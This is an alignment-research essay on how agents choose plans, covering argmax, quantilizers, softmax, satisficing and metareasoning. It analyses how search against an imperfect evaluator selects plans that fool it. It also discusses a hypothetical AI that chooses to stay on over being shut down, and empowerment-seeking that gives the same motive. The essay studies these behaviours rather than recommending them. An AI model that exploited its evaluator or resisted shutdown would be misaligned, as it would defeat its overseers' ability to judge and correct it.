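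Incentives matter as well as the amount of search. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay on using some AI systems to train or check others, says a main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it is trained on the helper's output or has plenty of computing power to develop an exploit. It is less likely to do so if its goal has little to do with the helper's output.

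Selection pressure can also come from training, before the agent makes any plans. In actor-critic learning, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good they are, and training pushes the actor towards what the critic rates highly. Someone arguing against the commenter behind ThermodynamicBot pointed out that the actor learns only from situations it has been in. If it never made counterfeit money during training, then training never reinforced counterfeiting, however highly the critic would have rated it.

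The commenter answered by imagining a critic that overrates blue diamonds. The actor learns to favour blue, and may paint its diamonds if it later finds a bucket of blue paint. The two examples are compatible, because training can teach an actor only about the flaws in the critic that it encounters.

### Satisficers

Several rules for choosing fall between argmax and ignoring the scores. They are meant to produce what alignment researchers call mild optimisation. For example, an AI asked to paint a car pink should paint it and stop.

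An agent with a limited goal can still be an ordinary maximiser. *Mild optimization*, a reference article on the subject, considers an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra pink cars add no utility, but the AI can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, and a 0.9999 chance of a pink car is better than a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes success slightly more probable, the AI prefers to do that.

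A satisficer instead has a limit in its rule for choosing: it accepts any plan whose expected utility is above a threshold, such as 0.95. The agent can paint one car and stop, but it can just as freely do something extreme, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success passes too. It may also be free to replace itself with a maximiser. The rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent chooses, so the selection pressure could be anything from slight to extreme.

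Choosing at random among the acceptable plans would settle this, but Turner thought that a random plan above a high threshold might still tend to involve building a hostile superintelligence, because a short opening appears in more plans than a long one. If there are b possible actions at each step, b^(T−m) plans of length T begin with a given sequence of m steps. An opening ten steps shorter therefore appears in b^10 times as many plans, or 1,024 times as many even with only two actions per step. If writing a program to do the persuading takes fewer steps than persuading someone directly, most successful plans will contain the program.

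This argument assumes that every sequence of actions is equally likely, so it is much weaker for an agent that picks from the sort of ideas it normally has.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, proposed by AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, makes that base distribution part of the rule. The agent starts with a distribution over plans that it has some reason to trust, such as what a person would do, and ranks the plans by score. It keeps the top fraction q of the probability, say 1%, and draws one plan at random from that part, in proportion to the plans' original probabilities.

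Each plan in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other plan drops to zero. (A plan that straddles the cut-off falls in between.) So r(x) ≤ p(x)/q for every plan. If c(x) is any cost that is never negative, including one that the evaluator misses completely, then

E_r[c] = Σ r(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(x) c(x) = E_p[c]/q

With q = 1%, a quantilizer's expected damage is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If a person acting normally would cause $5 of hidden damage on average, the quantilizer would cause at most $500 on average. The bound holds no matter how badly the evaluator overrates a plan.

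Taking the best of n random draws from the base distribution has a similar guarantee. The chance that a plan turns up in n draws is at most n times its original probability, so the expected harm is at most n times the base level. This gives some support to Turner's remark that he considers about three plans in a session. If those plans are independent samples of how he normally thinks, picking the best of them at most triples the expected harm of acting on the first plan that comes to mind. For an agent that considers a million plans, the bound is a million times the base level, which is little reassurance.

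Despite this guarantee, a quantilizer can do worse than argmax. In the earlier example of a million plans with normally distributed values and errors, argmax selected a plan worth 3.44 on average. A 1% quantilizer would average 1.88, because it picks at random from the top 10,000 plans. Where the evaluator's errors are mild, no benefit offsets this loss.

*Mild optimization* also explains the sense in which a quantilizer is itself a maximiser. Suppose an adversary can assign hidden harms to plans, as long as the average harm under the base distribution p stays below a limit C. If the agent chooses plans from a distribution r, the adversary does the most damage by putting all the harm on the plan with the highest ratio r(x)/p(x), which gives an expected harm of C × max r(x)/p(x). An agent that allows for this will cap the ratio and, within the cap, favour the plans with the highest scores,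 which is exactly what a quantilizer does. So a quantilizer maximises something, but it chooses a whole distribution over plans and has a reason not to concentrate on any single one.

Turner asked where the base distribution and the threshold q would come from, and whether any threshold would work if the base were uniform over all plans. Probably none would, because the top 1% of random movements are still random movements, and an agent that made q small enough to reach a working plan would lose the safety guarantee. One commenter described quantilizing as a dial that trades safety against capability.

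A base distribution learned from people is more promising, but it may do little to limit harm when the prompt is unlikely (RyanCarey 2021, *RyanCarey's Shortform*). A language model that imitates human text can count as a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a person would have written the prompt. If that probability is one in a billion, the model's expected harm could be up to a billion times that of ordinary human writing.

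### The dispute over softmax

Softmax gives every option some chance and favours the ones with higher scores. It chooses option i with probability

exp(s_i/T) ÷ Σ_j exp(s_j/T)

where s_i is the option's score and T is a number called the temperature. At a very high temperature, all options are about equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, softmax turns into argmax.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argued that no useful general AI will be built on argmax. Each step into the future adds uncertainty, partly because the agent has to approximate and partly because of physics, so an agent that picks the highest estimate of a far-off value is mostly selecting noise. Cannell thought handling the uncertainty correctly leads to something more like softmax, and that warnings about argmax don't apply to real planners.

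Dai asked which of the standard warnings would change. He imagined a superintelligent AI that has a flawed utility function and expects far more utility from staying on than from being shut down. It would choose to stay on almost every time if it used softmax. If shutting down scores 0 and staying on scores 10, the AI stays on with probability 0.99995 at temperature 1.

Cannell replied that this example assumes the designers have already failed. He was disputing the more specific argument that an AI needs argmax to compete and that argmax then magnifies any slight error in its utility function, more so the further ahead it plans. He thought compounding uncertainty has the opposite effect. It blurs distant values so much that agents with different utility functions all seek empowerment, roughly the ability to influence what happens later, so small errors in the utility function stop mattering.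 Dai read Cannell's fuller explanation and still didn't see why the argument would fail with softmax in place of argmax.

Dai is right about softmax, but in Cannell's argument uncertainty shrinks the differences between scores before the agent applies softmax. Suppose the variance of the errors is 99 times that of the true values. The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse then keeps 1% of each score, so a gap of 10 becomes 0.1 and softmax picks the better-looking option only 52% of the time. But this requires knowing how large the errors are. If the agent applies the same correction to an adversarial plan that scores a billion, the plan still scores ten million and wins.

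Empowerment isn't very reassuring either. An AI that has been shut down can't influence anything, so an AI that seeks empowerment has the same reason to stay on as the one in Dai's example. Empowerment also isn't clearly an alternative to maximising. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) studies a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions. The paper shows that one term in this agent's planning can be read as an empowerment objective, and links this to power-seeking.

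We can compare the rules using a made-up case in which an agent has a million plans. 990,000 are useless and score 0, 9,999 are sound and score 1, and the last is adversarial and scores either 10 or 20. The table gives the chance that the agent carries out the adversarial plan under each rule.

| Rule | Adversarial plan scores 10 | Adversarial plan scores 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random, ignoring scores | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
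| Satisficer that takes the first plan it finds scoring at least 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer with q = 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Best of 100 random draws | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Best of a million random draws | 63% | 63% |
| Softmax at temperature 1 | 2.1% | 99.8% |
| Argmax | 100% | 100% |

Only softmax is sensitive to how overrated the adversarial plan is. If that plan scores 10, softmax will probably choose an ordinary plan because there are so many of them. From a score of about 14, the adversarial plan is more likely to be chosen than all the others combined. Turner worries about plans with astronomical scores, and softmax offers almost no protection against those.

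### Is sampling a kind of maximising?

Foster thought that some people were confusing two procedures that use different code and produce different outputs. One samples from a generative model, which has learned what plans or texts normally look like, on the condition that the result has some property. The other searches for whatever scores highest on that property.

Another commenter answered that sampling is basically argmax with a cost for departing from the model. Let p be the model's distribution and u the score. The agent chooses a distribution r so as to maximise

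E_r[u] − KL(r‖p), where KL(r‖p) = Σ r(x) ln(r(x)/p(x))

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best r, define r*(x) = p(x) exp(u(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) exp(u(x)) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(x) = ln r*(x) − ln p(x) + ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the terms in p and leaves

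E_r[u] − KL(r‖p) = ln Z − KL(r‖r*)

Since Z doesn't depend on r, the objective is highest when KL(r‖r*) is zero, which means r = r*. The best distribution is therefore proportional to p·exp(u). If p is uniform, this is softmax at temperature 1.

Sampling under a condition is closely related to weighting outputs by exp(u). *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, a technical article on steering generative models, writes it as the model's distribution multiplied by 1 for outputs that meet the condition and by 0 for the rest. Since exp(u) is always above zero, it matches these weights only in the limit where u is 0 for outputs that meet the condition and approaches minus infinity for the rest.

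Foster accepted the general idea but denied that it settled the matter. The derivation shows that the distribution solves a maximisation problem, but not that a single sample from it maximises anything.

Another commenter tried to refute the equivalence with an example. Suppose you want GPT-3, an early large language model, to write a 600-token essay praising a company (a token is a word or part of one). You could have it write five essays, keep the one that a sentiment classifier rates most positive, and probably get something reasonable. Or you could search all possible essays for the highest sentiment score, with a penalty for improbable text. The commenter expected that search to return "good good good good" for 600 tokens.

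He thought this might happen even with a perfect model of language, because natural essays share their probability among an enormous number of alternatives. As an invented example, if each token of natural prose carries 3 bits of surprise, any particular 600-token essay has a probability of about 2^−1800. The probability of falling into a loop of "good" might be only 2^−100, but once in the loop, each further "good" is 99% certain, so 600 of them lower the probability only to about 2^−109. The degenerate essay is therefore vastly more probable than any single natural one, although a sampler would practically never produce it.

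The commenter who had given the derivation replied that the example gets the penalty wrong, because the KL term applies to a whole distribution and no penalty on single essays can reproduce it. In defending the algebra this way, the commenter concedes Foster's point, since the maximisation is over distributions rather than essays.

A sample can also be the result of an argmax over single options. *A∗ Sampling*, a paper on drawing exact samples from complicated distributions, builds on the Gumbel-max trick. This trick adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to every option's score and picks the option with the highest total. The chosen option is an exact softmax sample.

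Applied to the essays, the trick takes the argmax of ln p(x) + u(x) + noise. Without the noise, "good good good" may score highest. But the noise gives each natural essay its own random bonus, and there are so many of these essays that one will almost certainly outscore the degenerate essay. So Foster's claim is too strong if it means that no argmax over single options can produce a sample. It holds for an argmax over a fixed score, which is the kind that makes adversarial inputs dangerous. The noise changes every time, so the search doesn't keep returning to the same flaw.

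Foster and his opponent still disagreed about extreme cases. If the model would almost never meet the condition, or if the scores cover a very wide range, p·exp(u) can end up far from p. Foster expected the output to be mostly nonsense, for the same reasons as in the optimizer's curse. His opponent thought that a more capable AI might instead have large and robust effects on the world. In either case, learning p from sensible examples no longer gives much protection.

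### Learned models and small steps

Plain sampling from a learned model does not optimize against an evaluator. For example, a model trained only on photographs of faces produces faces without anything rating how face-like they are. Its mistakes come from training, and drawing a million samples doesn't make the individual samples worse.

Sampling steered by a score is a different case. One commenter compared human planning to classifier-guided diffusion, in which a generative model gradually turns noise into a plausible image while a classifier nudges each step towards a label such as "dog". He thought the brain likewise combines a sense of which plans are plausible with a judgement of whether they would work. Another participant asked whether this is just optimising for an evaluator that also rewards plausibility. It may be, but the plausibility then has to withstand the nudging. Researchers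 who build such image generators have noted that the guidance resembles an attempt to fool the classifier.

Those nudges are a form of local hill-climbing, which means making repeated small improvements. It stops when no small change helps, so it can miss the highest score. Suppose six plans in a row score 2, 4, 7, 5, 3 and 50, and each small change moves the agent one place along. An agent that starts at the first plan climbs to 7 and stops, though it might reach 50 if it started at the fifth.

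Hill-climbing therefore has no guarantee like the quantilizer's, and its safety depends on where it starts and which higher-scoring options it can reach from there. It is a common way to fool image classifiers. The search changes every pixel very slightly in a direction that raises the score for a wrong label, and with so many pixels there is usually such a direction. Plans may be harder to exploit this way, because changing one step often breaks the rest of the plan, and the score then falls before the search gets near a flaw.

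## Whether choosing how to think is itself maximisation

Quantilizing, softmax and hill-climbing are ways of choosing among plans, but a reflective agent also chooses how to search for plans. According to the meta-level claim, this choice is itself an argmax, so an agent that protects itself by reflection is still maximising.

To put this formally, let M be the set of search procedures the agent could use. One might be "list every plan and take the highest score", and another "think of three familiar ideas and take the best". Let Q(m) be the agent's estimate of how well things will go if it uses procedure m. A careful agent estimates Q for each procedure and then uses

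m* = argmax Q(m), over all m in M

Suppose Turner's diamond-making agent predicts that an exhaustive search would lead to 2 diamonds, because some plan would fool it, and that considering only three familiar ideas would lead to 500. It chooses the second procedure because it expects more diamonds from it, so it avoids an argmax over plans by performing an argmax over procedures for choosing a plan.

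Much depends on what Q estimates. Let A_m be the set of plans that procedure m considers, and s(p) the evaluator's score for plan p. An agent could rate each procedure by the highest score it would turn up, but

max over m of [max of s(p) over A_m] = max of s(p) over all the sets A_m combined

This agent therefore ends up with the highest-scoring plan that any of its procedures covers, just as if it had never thought about procedures. Turner's agent also performs an argmax over M, but it predicts how many diamonds it would actually get by using a procedure and acting on the result. It therefore gives exhaustive search a low score and does not go back to picking the highest-scoring plan.

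### Dai's question and Turner's answer

Dai asked whether an agent is still doing argmax over the plans it hasn't ruled out. This is the same objection, applied to choosing among plans rather than choosing how to think. Turner rejected the term "argmax" because of what he notices when he plans.

He said that most of his planning happens before he compares any plans, through his sense of what plans normally look like, his habits of thought and his snap judgements about what to think about next. He asked how many plans Dai considers for going to the store. If Dai considers only one or two, a theory about picking the best of them leaves out nearly everything that determines how Dai gets there.

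Dai wondered whether they disagreed only about presentation. He also offered a comparison with people who fund charitable projects, who consider far more proposals than an ordinary donor does. Some applicants write their proposals to win approval, but nobody says such funding is doomed because it amounts to argmaxing against an evaluator. The funders know the danger and try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner replied that funders have to live with applicants who want status and power, whereas someone designing a new system can leave out any part whose aim is to win the evaluator's approval.

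Turner's answer works well for habits, because if a plan never occurs to someone, they haven't compared it with anything. But Turner also says that a wise agent closes off large parts of the search space and uses its resources effectively. To know which uses are effective, the agent has to compare them. His diamond-making agent does this when it predicts that working on synthesis will lead to more diamonds than simulating superintelligences.

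### Settling for good enough

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether settling for "good enough" is a real alternative to maximising. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that people and firms lack the time and information to find the best option. He suggested that they satisfice instead, which means accepting an option that meets a threshold he called the aspiration level. But Slote (1985) notes in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* that Simon also said a firm with several options above its aspiration level will take the best one it knows of. Simon's satisficer therefore still performs an argmax over the acceptable options it knows of.

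Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop looking. A satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimizer keeps going until the end of the line, or until time runs out, and takes the best meal. Schmidtz also describes a "subtle optimizer", who stops when further search costs more than it is expected to gain. She keeps looking as long as

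P × G − C > 0

where P is the probability of finding something better, G is how much better it would be, and C is the cost of looking. (Schmidtz writes "the utility of finding a better option" in place of G. The formula works only if this means the gain over the best option so far, since otherwise the subtle optimizer would almost never stop.)

Suppose someone is selling a house and has an offer of $300,000. Waiting another week costs her $1,500 and has a 20% chance of bringing an offer that is $10,000 higher. The expected gain is $2,000, so she waits. If the chance were 10%, the expected gain would be $1,000 and she would sell. A satisficer who had decided that $300,000 was enough would sell in both cases, and wouldn't need to know the chance of a better offer.

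The two rules need different information, so Schmidtz thinks neither reduces to the other, even when they lead someone to stop at the same point. The subtle optimizer's information can also take more effort to gather than it is worth. Someone who wants to stop looking for better toothpaste at exactly the right moment has to find out how likely a better brand is, which makes less sense than the original search. Schmidtz agrees that a rough idea of the right moment will do, but he points out that this means satisficing about when to stop.

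Schmidtz still thinks satisficing makes sense only as part of some larger aim. We settle for a good enough house so that we have time for other things and life as a whole goes better. Suppose a seller receives firm offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger. Schmidtz thinks it would be irrational to take the smaller on the grounds that it is good enough, since the larger is good enough too.

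Slote goes further and thinks it can be rational to turn down a better option that is available. Someone who isn't hungry may refuse a free snack he would enjoy, although he is neither dieting nor busy, because he is fine as he is. A fairy-tale hero who gets one wish may ask for enough money to live comfortably, knowing he could have more.

Critics reply that such people are still maximising something. *We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical paper against satisficing, describes a traveller who stays on the Italian Riviera although she would be happier in Rome. Suppose she has seven days left, a day in Rome is worth 12 units, a day on the Riviera is worth 10, and the trip to Rome takes a day and subtracts 2 units for hassle. Going to Rome is then worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, the same as staying on the Riviera (7 × 10 = 70). One more unit of hassle would make staying the best choice, so we can't tell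 from what she does whether she is satisficing. The paper also argues that anything that makes the good-enough option worth choosing must add enough value to make it the best option. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, David Thorstad calls the general worry the "rational inevitability of maximization".

This argument is too easy to make if we can add any value that makes the person's choice count as maximisation. We need to know what the person was aiming at.

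In *How to Think About Satisficing*, the philosopher Chris Tucker uses two characters to show what counts as satisficing. Mary wants as much of the good as she can get, but sometimes takes less because of something else she cares about, such as another person's rights. Suzy has no desire to get as much as she can. She aims for good enough purely for its own sake, and only she is a satisficer by Tucker's definition. He thinks nearly everyone who has defended satisficing, including Slote, has defended something closer to Mary's approach. He also thinks the main objections to Suzy's approach fail, so for now he sees no good argument for or against it.

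Tucker mentions a third sort of person, whom Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan described. She wants the most good possible, but learns that she will get it only if she makes a habit of aiming for what is good enough for its own sake. She then develops the habit. Tucker doesn't count her as a satisficer because her ultimate aim is still the maximum.

Turner's agent is like her. It gives up exhaustive search to get more diamonds, not because it has enough of them. So even a successful defence of Suzy would not show that this agent has stopped aiming to maximise. But an agent can aim for a maximum without maximising in every decision, and only its decisions expose it to adversarial inputs.

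Wolfgang Schwarz's *A desire that thwarts decision theory* describes an agent who likes apples but cares more about not maximising expected utility. The agent is offered an apple or a banana. If only the apple maximises expected utility, choosing it has a drawback that outweighs the taste, so the banana is better. If only the banana does, the apple is better because it is tasty and avoids the drawback. If they tie, both have the drawback, and the apple is better because of its taste. Each assumption leads to a contradiction, so at least one option has no well-defined expected utility. Turner's agent avoids this problem because it doesn't object to maximising as such. It objects to one method of search because that method leads to few diamonds.

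### The value of a computation

Computer scientists have a theory of how to choose thoughts, and it is openly a theory of maximisation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it around 1990 under the name rational metareasoning. The value of a computation is the amount by which it is expected to improve the final choice, minus its cost:

VOC(c) = E[value of the best action after c] − value of the best action now − cost of c

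The agent carries out the computation with the highest value. If none has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) writes this rule as an argmax over computations, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) weighs benefits against drawbacks in the same way for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces.

Suppose an agent has a familiar process that makes 10 diamonds and a new one that makes 20 with probability 0.4 and none otherwise. The new process makes 8 diamonds on average, so without further thought the agent would use the familiar one.

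The agent could first run a full simulation, which would show for certain whether the new process works. It would then expect 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 diamonds, an improvement of 4. If the simulation uses resources that could have made 3 diamonds, the expected net gain is 1 diamond.

It could also do a rough calculation that costs 0.5 diamonds and is right 80% of the time. The agent will get a correct "works" with probability 0.32, a false "works" with probability 0.12, which leads to no diamonds, and "doesn't work" with probability 0.56. It can therefore expect 0.32 × 20 + 0.56 × 10 = 12 diamonds, an improvement of 2, or 1.5 after subtracting the cost of the calculation. The agent does the rough calculation and acts on the answer. Whichever answer it gets, running the simulation as well would no longer be worth 3 diamonds.

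Strictly, the value of a computation should include the value of later computations it makes worthwhile. Suppose an agent's current process makes 10 diamonds, and a different process makes 18 if two independent conditions both hold, each with probability one half, and none otherwise. Checking only one condition is a waste because it can't change the agent's choice. Even if that condition holds, the different process makes only 9 diamonds on average. But an agent that checks the second condition whenever the first one holds will find that both hold a quarter of the time, which raises its average from 10 to 12. If each check uses up 0.5 diamonds, the agent uses 0.75 on average, so starting to check has a value of 1.25.

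An agent usually can't work out all these consequences. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that the exact value is generally intractable and describes approximations. One is to value each computation as if it were the last, which would make the agent in this example give up too early. So in practice, an agent that maximises over computations is maximising an estimate.

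The standard theory also leaves out the danger that Turner's agent is worried about. Apart from its cost, a computation can never have a negative value:

E[max of U(a) after c] ≥ max of E[U(a) after c] = max of U(a) now

where U(a) is the agent's estimate of the value of action a. The first step holds because choosing after seeing the result is at least as good as choosing beforehand. The second assumes that the agent trusts its future estimates, so that on average they equal its present ones. Turner's agent makes no such assumption, since it expects some thoughts to mislead it.

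To allow for this, the agent can judge its future choice by its present beliefs. Suppose it has a plan worth 10 and could read a stranger's proposal with no effort. There is an 80% chance that the proposal leads to a plan worth 12 and a 20% chance that it tricks the agent into a plan worth nothing. Reading it changes the agent's expected value by 0.8 × 12 − 10 = −0.4, so the agent declines, even though after reading it would be pleased with its choice whether or not it was tricked. If the chance of a trick were 10%, the change would be +0.8, and the agent would read the proposal.

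With this change, the theory describes reflective self-protection quite well. The agent still picks the computation with the highest value, so Turner's example, taken literally, is a case of meta-level argmax.

### Leaving the maximising to the designer

Choosing computations well also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) observes that optimality at one level requires a great deal of computation one level up. If the reasoner is good, perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, though a moderate amount may do better than either.

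Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, respond by moving the maximisation out of the agent. They reject perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every instant, because thinking takes time. They also reject rationality that only requires reaching the right answer eventually, because a chess program that meets this standard might take 10^50 times too long. They argue that finding the best sequence of computations for each decision is seldom useful, because it is often harder than making the original decision.

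They propose to optimise the program. Let L be the set of all programs that a given machine can run, and V(l) the average utility of running program l in the situations it will meet. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l* = argmax V(l), over all l in L

This is an argmax, but the utility function in it belongs to the designer. The agent need not contain any representation of it.

One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose it can read addresses with any of three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after six seconds, the best program runs only the five-second procedure. The machine doesn't compare the procedures when it runs this program, because the designer has already compared them.

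Bounded optimality specifies a program that the machine can run, but not how to find it. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which.

The definition also leaves open what the best program does. It might follow a few good habits, or it might be a metareasoner that repeatedly takes an argmax over computations. So an agent can be the product of maximisation without maximising anything itself. Turner makes roughly this point about habits that come from training. Whether a bounded-optimal agent itself maximises depends on its machine and its environment.

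### Deciding how to decide

If an agent needs a procedure to choose a plan, it seems to need another procedure to choose that procedure, and so on for ever. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed a version of this puzzle in 1967. According to expected utility theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should first work the digit out, even if this costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. People do stop at some level, and Hanti Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop. The philosopher Holly Smith, in *Deciding How to Decide*, asks whether there is a regress problem at all.

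Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, points out that some regresses are harmless. If the decision stays the same from some level upwards, the agent can stop there. He then gives a case where the decision never settles, adapted from his earlier work with Bernard Walliser.

In Mongin's case, a firm's best output depends on the wage, say 200 units when wages are low and 100 when they are high. The firm employs programmers to work out its production rule, and Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to work out the more different outputs it includes. When wages are high, the firm would therefore be better off with the cheaper rule "always make 100", which gives the same output. When wages are low, the same is true of "always make 200". The firm then needs a rule for choosing between these two according to the wage. That rule also has two possible results, so at the next level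 up the firm would be better off with a simpler one. The same problem recurs at every level, because no calculation takes its own cost into account.

Mongin concludes that optimising can be positively irrational, though he presents this as an argument, not a theorem. The result depends on his assumptions, particularly that the wage affects the cost of calculation at every level. In the version with two wages, output is also the same at every level, so the firm loses little by stopping early. In other cases, counting the cost of calculation can change the decision.

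Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tries to end the regress with a fixed point. He imagines someone choosing between $100 and a payment that depends on a complicated function. For example, the payment might be nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The person knows how the function is defined but not its value. They can choose a payment immediately or try to calculate the value first. They may be unsure how hard the calculation is, so they can also read a book on algorithms before deciding whether to calculate, and so on.

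Lipman builds the set of options in stages. He starts with the actions and the person's uncertainty about them, then adds every way of reducing that uncertainty as a further option. The new options bring new uncertainty, which calls for more options. In general this doesn't end after any finite number of stages, or even after an infinite sequence of them (first, second, third and so on). But Lipman proves that if the construction continues far enough beyond that sequence, and there is a limit on how much a single computation can reveal, the set stops growing. It then contains every way the person could improve his view of the options in the set. There is nothing further to consider first, so Lipman thinks the person must choose whatever he perceives as best.

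This is good support for the meta-level claim, since it puts acting and thinking into one enormous set and has the agent take the argmax. (Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, uses the same kind of solution for people who are unsure which theory of decision is right, and then which theory to use for settling that.)

Lipman has the theorist go through the stages and doesn't assume that the agent does. His proof also doesn't show how to construct the final set. He takes the agent's perceptions as given and puts almost no restrictions on them, so if an agent always picks the first method that comes to mind, we can say that it perceives this method as best. The result therefore shows that we can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing what it perceives as best, but not that the agent compares many ways of thinking. Lipman also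 notes that no procedure in the set can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so an agent that doubts its method can't remove the doubt by applying that method.

A real agent usually stops the regress with a habit. For example, it has learned to spend five minutes on small decisions and doesn't ask whether five is the best number. Or it follows a rule that its designer built in. Mongin considers a firm that optimises up to some level and follows a fixed rule above it. He calls this firm boundedly rational and denies that it is optimising, although it may optimise a lot at the lower levels.

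Sometimes an agent can stop only by following a rule it did not choose by maximising. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An immortal has a bottle of wine that improves so fast that waiting another day is always worth it. No day is the best one to drink it, so an argmax over days has no answer. The sensible thing is to pick a day, such as New Year's Eve, and drink the wine then. An agent that could always improve its plan by thinking a little longer would be in the same position.

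An agent with finite time can't keep choosing how to choose, so it didn't select its highest-level procedure by comparing alternatives. This applies to an argmax planner as much as to Turner's agent. But the meta-level claim needs only one level of maximisation above the choice of plans, and some kinds of self-protection include that level.

### Which kinds of self-protection maximise

| How the agent protects itself | Is this an argmax over ways of thinking? |
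|---|---|
| It predicts the results of several search methods and uses the best | Yes, over the methods it compares |
| It works out the value of each possible computation and does the most valuable | Yes, at every step |
| It drops a method that it expects to do worse than its usual one | Yes, over two options |
| It uses the first method that meets a fixed standard | No |
| Dangerous plans don't occur to it, because of its habits | No |
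| It follows a safety rule that its designer built in | No |

Foster's agent, which gives up exhaustive search, belongs in the third row if it goes back to its usual method and in the first if it looks for the best replacement. The sampler that Turner relied on in his exchange with Shah belongs in the fifth row, because it proposes things to do with diamonds without comparing other ways of generating proposals.

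In the last three cases, some maximising may have happened outside the agent. A designer may have searched for the best standard or rule, and training may have favoured habits that scored well. This may explain where the habits and rules came from, but the agent itself isn't searching for a high-scoring way of thinking.

A habit also stays in the fifth row only while the agent doesn't reconsider it. Someone who has always considered three plans may wonder whether to consider five, or to ask a friend instead. If he predicts how each option would turn out and picks the most promising, he is choosing by Q(m), even if M has only three members. Turner expects capable agents to think about their own thinking, so they will probably do this fairly often.

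## When choosing how to search brings the same errors back

An agent that compares several ways of searching and uses the one it expects to work best is performing an argmax, so the formal objection holds for that agent. But the original problem returns only if the comparison is likely to select a serious error, and comparing a few ways of searching may be quite safe even when comparing every plan is not.

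### A rare flaw at two levels

Suppose again that one plan in a million fools the agent's evaluator and outscores every honest plan. The risk of considering such a plan was 0.0003% for an agent with three plans. For an agent with ten million, it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 = 99.995%

Suppose the agent first picks one of 20 search procedures, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw that makes it look best. For example, a style of brainstorming might produce exciting ideas that rarely work, and the agent hasn't noticed. The chance that at least one of the 20 has such a flaw is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. With 10,000 procedures, it is 99.995% again.

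So the agent that chooses among 20 procedures is much safer than the one that considers ten million plans, but less safe than an agent that considers three plans out of habit and never asks whether there is a better way. With these invented figures, choosing among 20 procedures is about as risky as considering 20,000 plans.

The figures also hold only if the flaws are independent. If the 20 procedures are variations on one brainstorming method, they will tend to either all have the flaw or all lack it, and the chance that any of them has it falls from 2% towards 0.1%. A flaw they all share also changes their ranking little.

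An agent can't protect itself this way if it compares every possible procedure. For each plan x there is a procedure "carry out x without considering anything else", so searching over all procedures includes searching over all plans. If the agent rates that procedure by the evaluator's score for x, it picks the adversarial plan, as before. Something other than the argmax, such as a habit or a designer's rule, has to keep the list of procedures short.

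How dangerous the choice is therefore depends on three things:

- how many procedures the agent compares
- how extreme its errors about them can be (the example simply assumed that any flaw is big enough to make a procedure look best)
- whether both levels share the same flaw, so that whatever makes a bad plan look good also makes the procedure that finds it look good

A flaw shared by an agent's evaluator and a separate check can remove the check's protection entirely. Suppose ten of the plans the agent is considering would fool its evaluator, and the check catches 99% of such plans. If the check's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If the check relies on the same false belief that makes the plans look good, all ten may get through. Similarly, if the mother in Turner's parable had to choose a place to plan, her crush might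 well make her overrate the gym.

Whether the levels share a flaw depends partly on how the agent rates its procedures. It could predict which plan a procedure would find and have the evaluator score that plan, but then the evaluator's errors carry over into the procedure's rating. Or it could check how many diamonds it got when it used the procedure before. Those results don't depend on the evaluator, as long as the agent counts its diamonds correctly.

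### Small errors cost little

The number of procedures doesn't matter if every error is small. Let v(m) be the true value of using procedure m, let Q(m) be the agent's estimate, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than ε in either direction. Call the procedure with the highest estimate the pick and the truly best one the champion. Then

v(pick) ≥ Q(pick) − ε ≥ Q(champion) − ε ≥ v(champion) − 2ε

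The first and last steps hold because no estimate is off by more than ε, and the middle step holds because the agent picks the procedure with the highest estimate. So the agent loses at most 2ε by choosing on its estimates, however many procedures it compares. If its estimates are always within 10 diamonds of the truth, it loses at most 20 diamonds. It can lose the full 20 if it estimates 510 for both a procedure worth 520 and one worth 500, then picks the one worth 500.

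Errors at the two levels add up. Suppose one of the procedures considers only familiar plans, and the evaluator's scores for those are off by at most δ. By the same proof, this procedure finds a plan within 2δ of the best familiar one. Choosing among procedures loses at most another 2ε, so the agent's plan is within 2δ + 2ε of the best familiar one. This holds however wrong the evaluator is about unfamiliar plans, provided the agent predicts to within ε how well each procedure would turn out.

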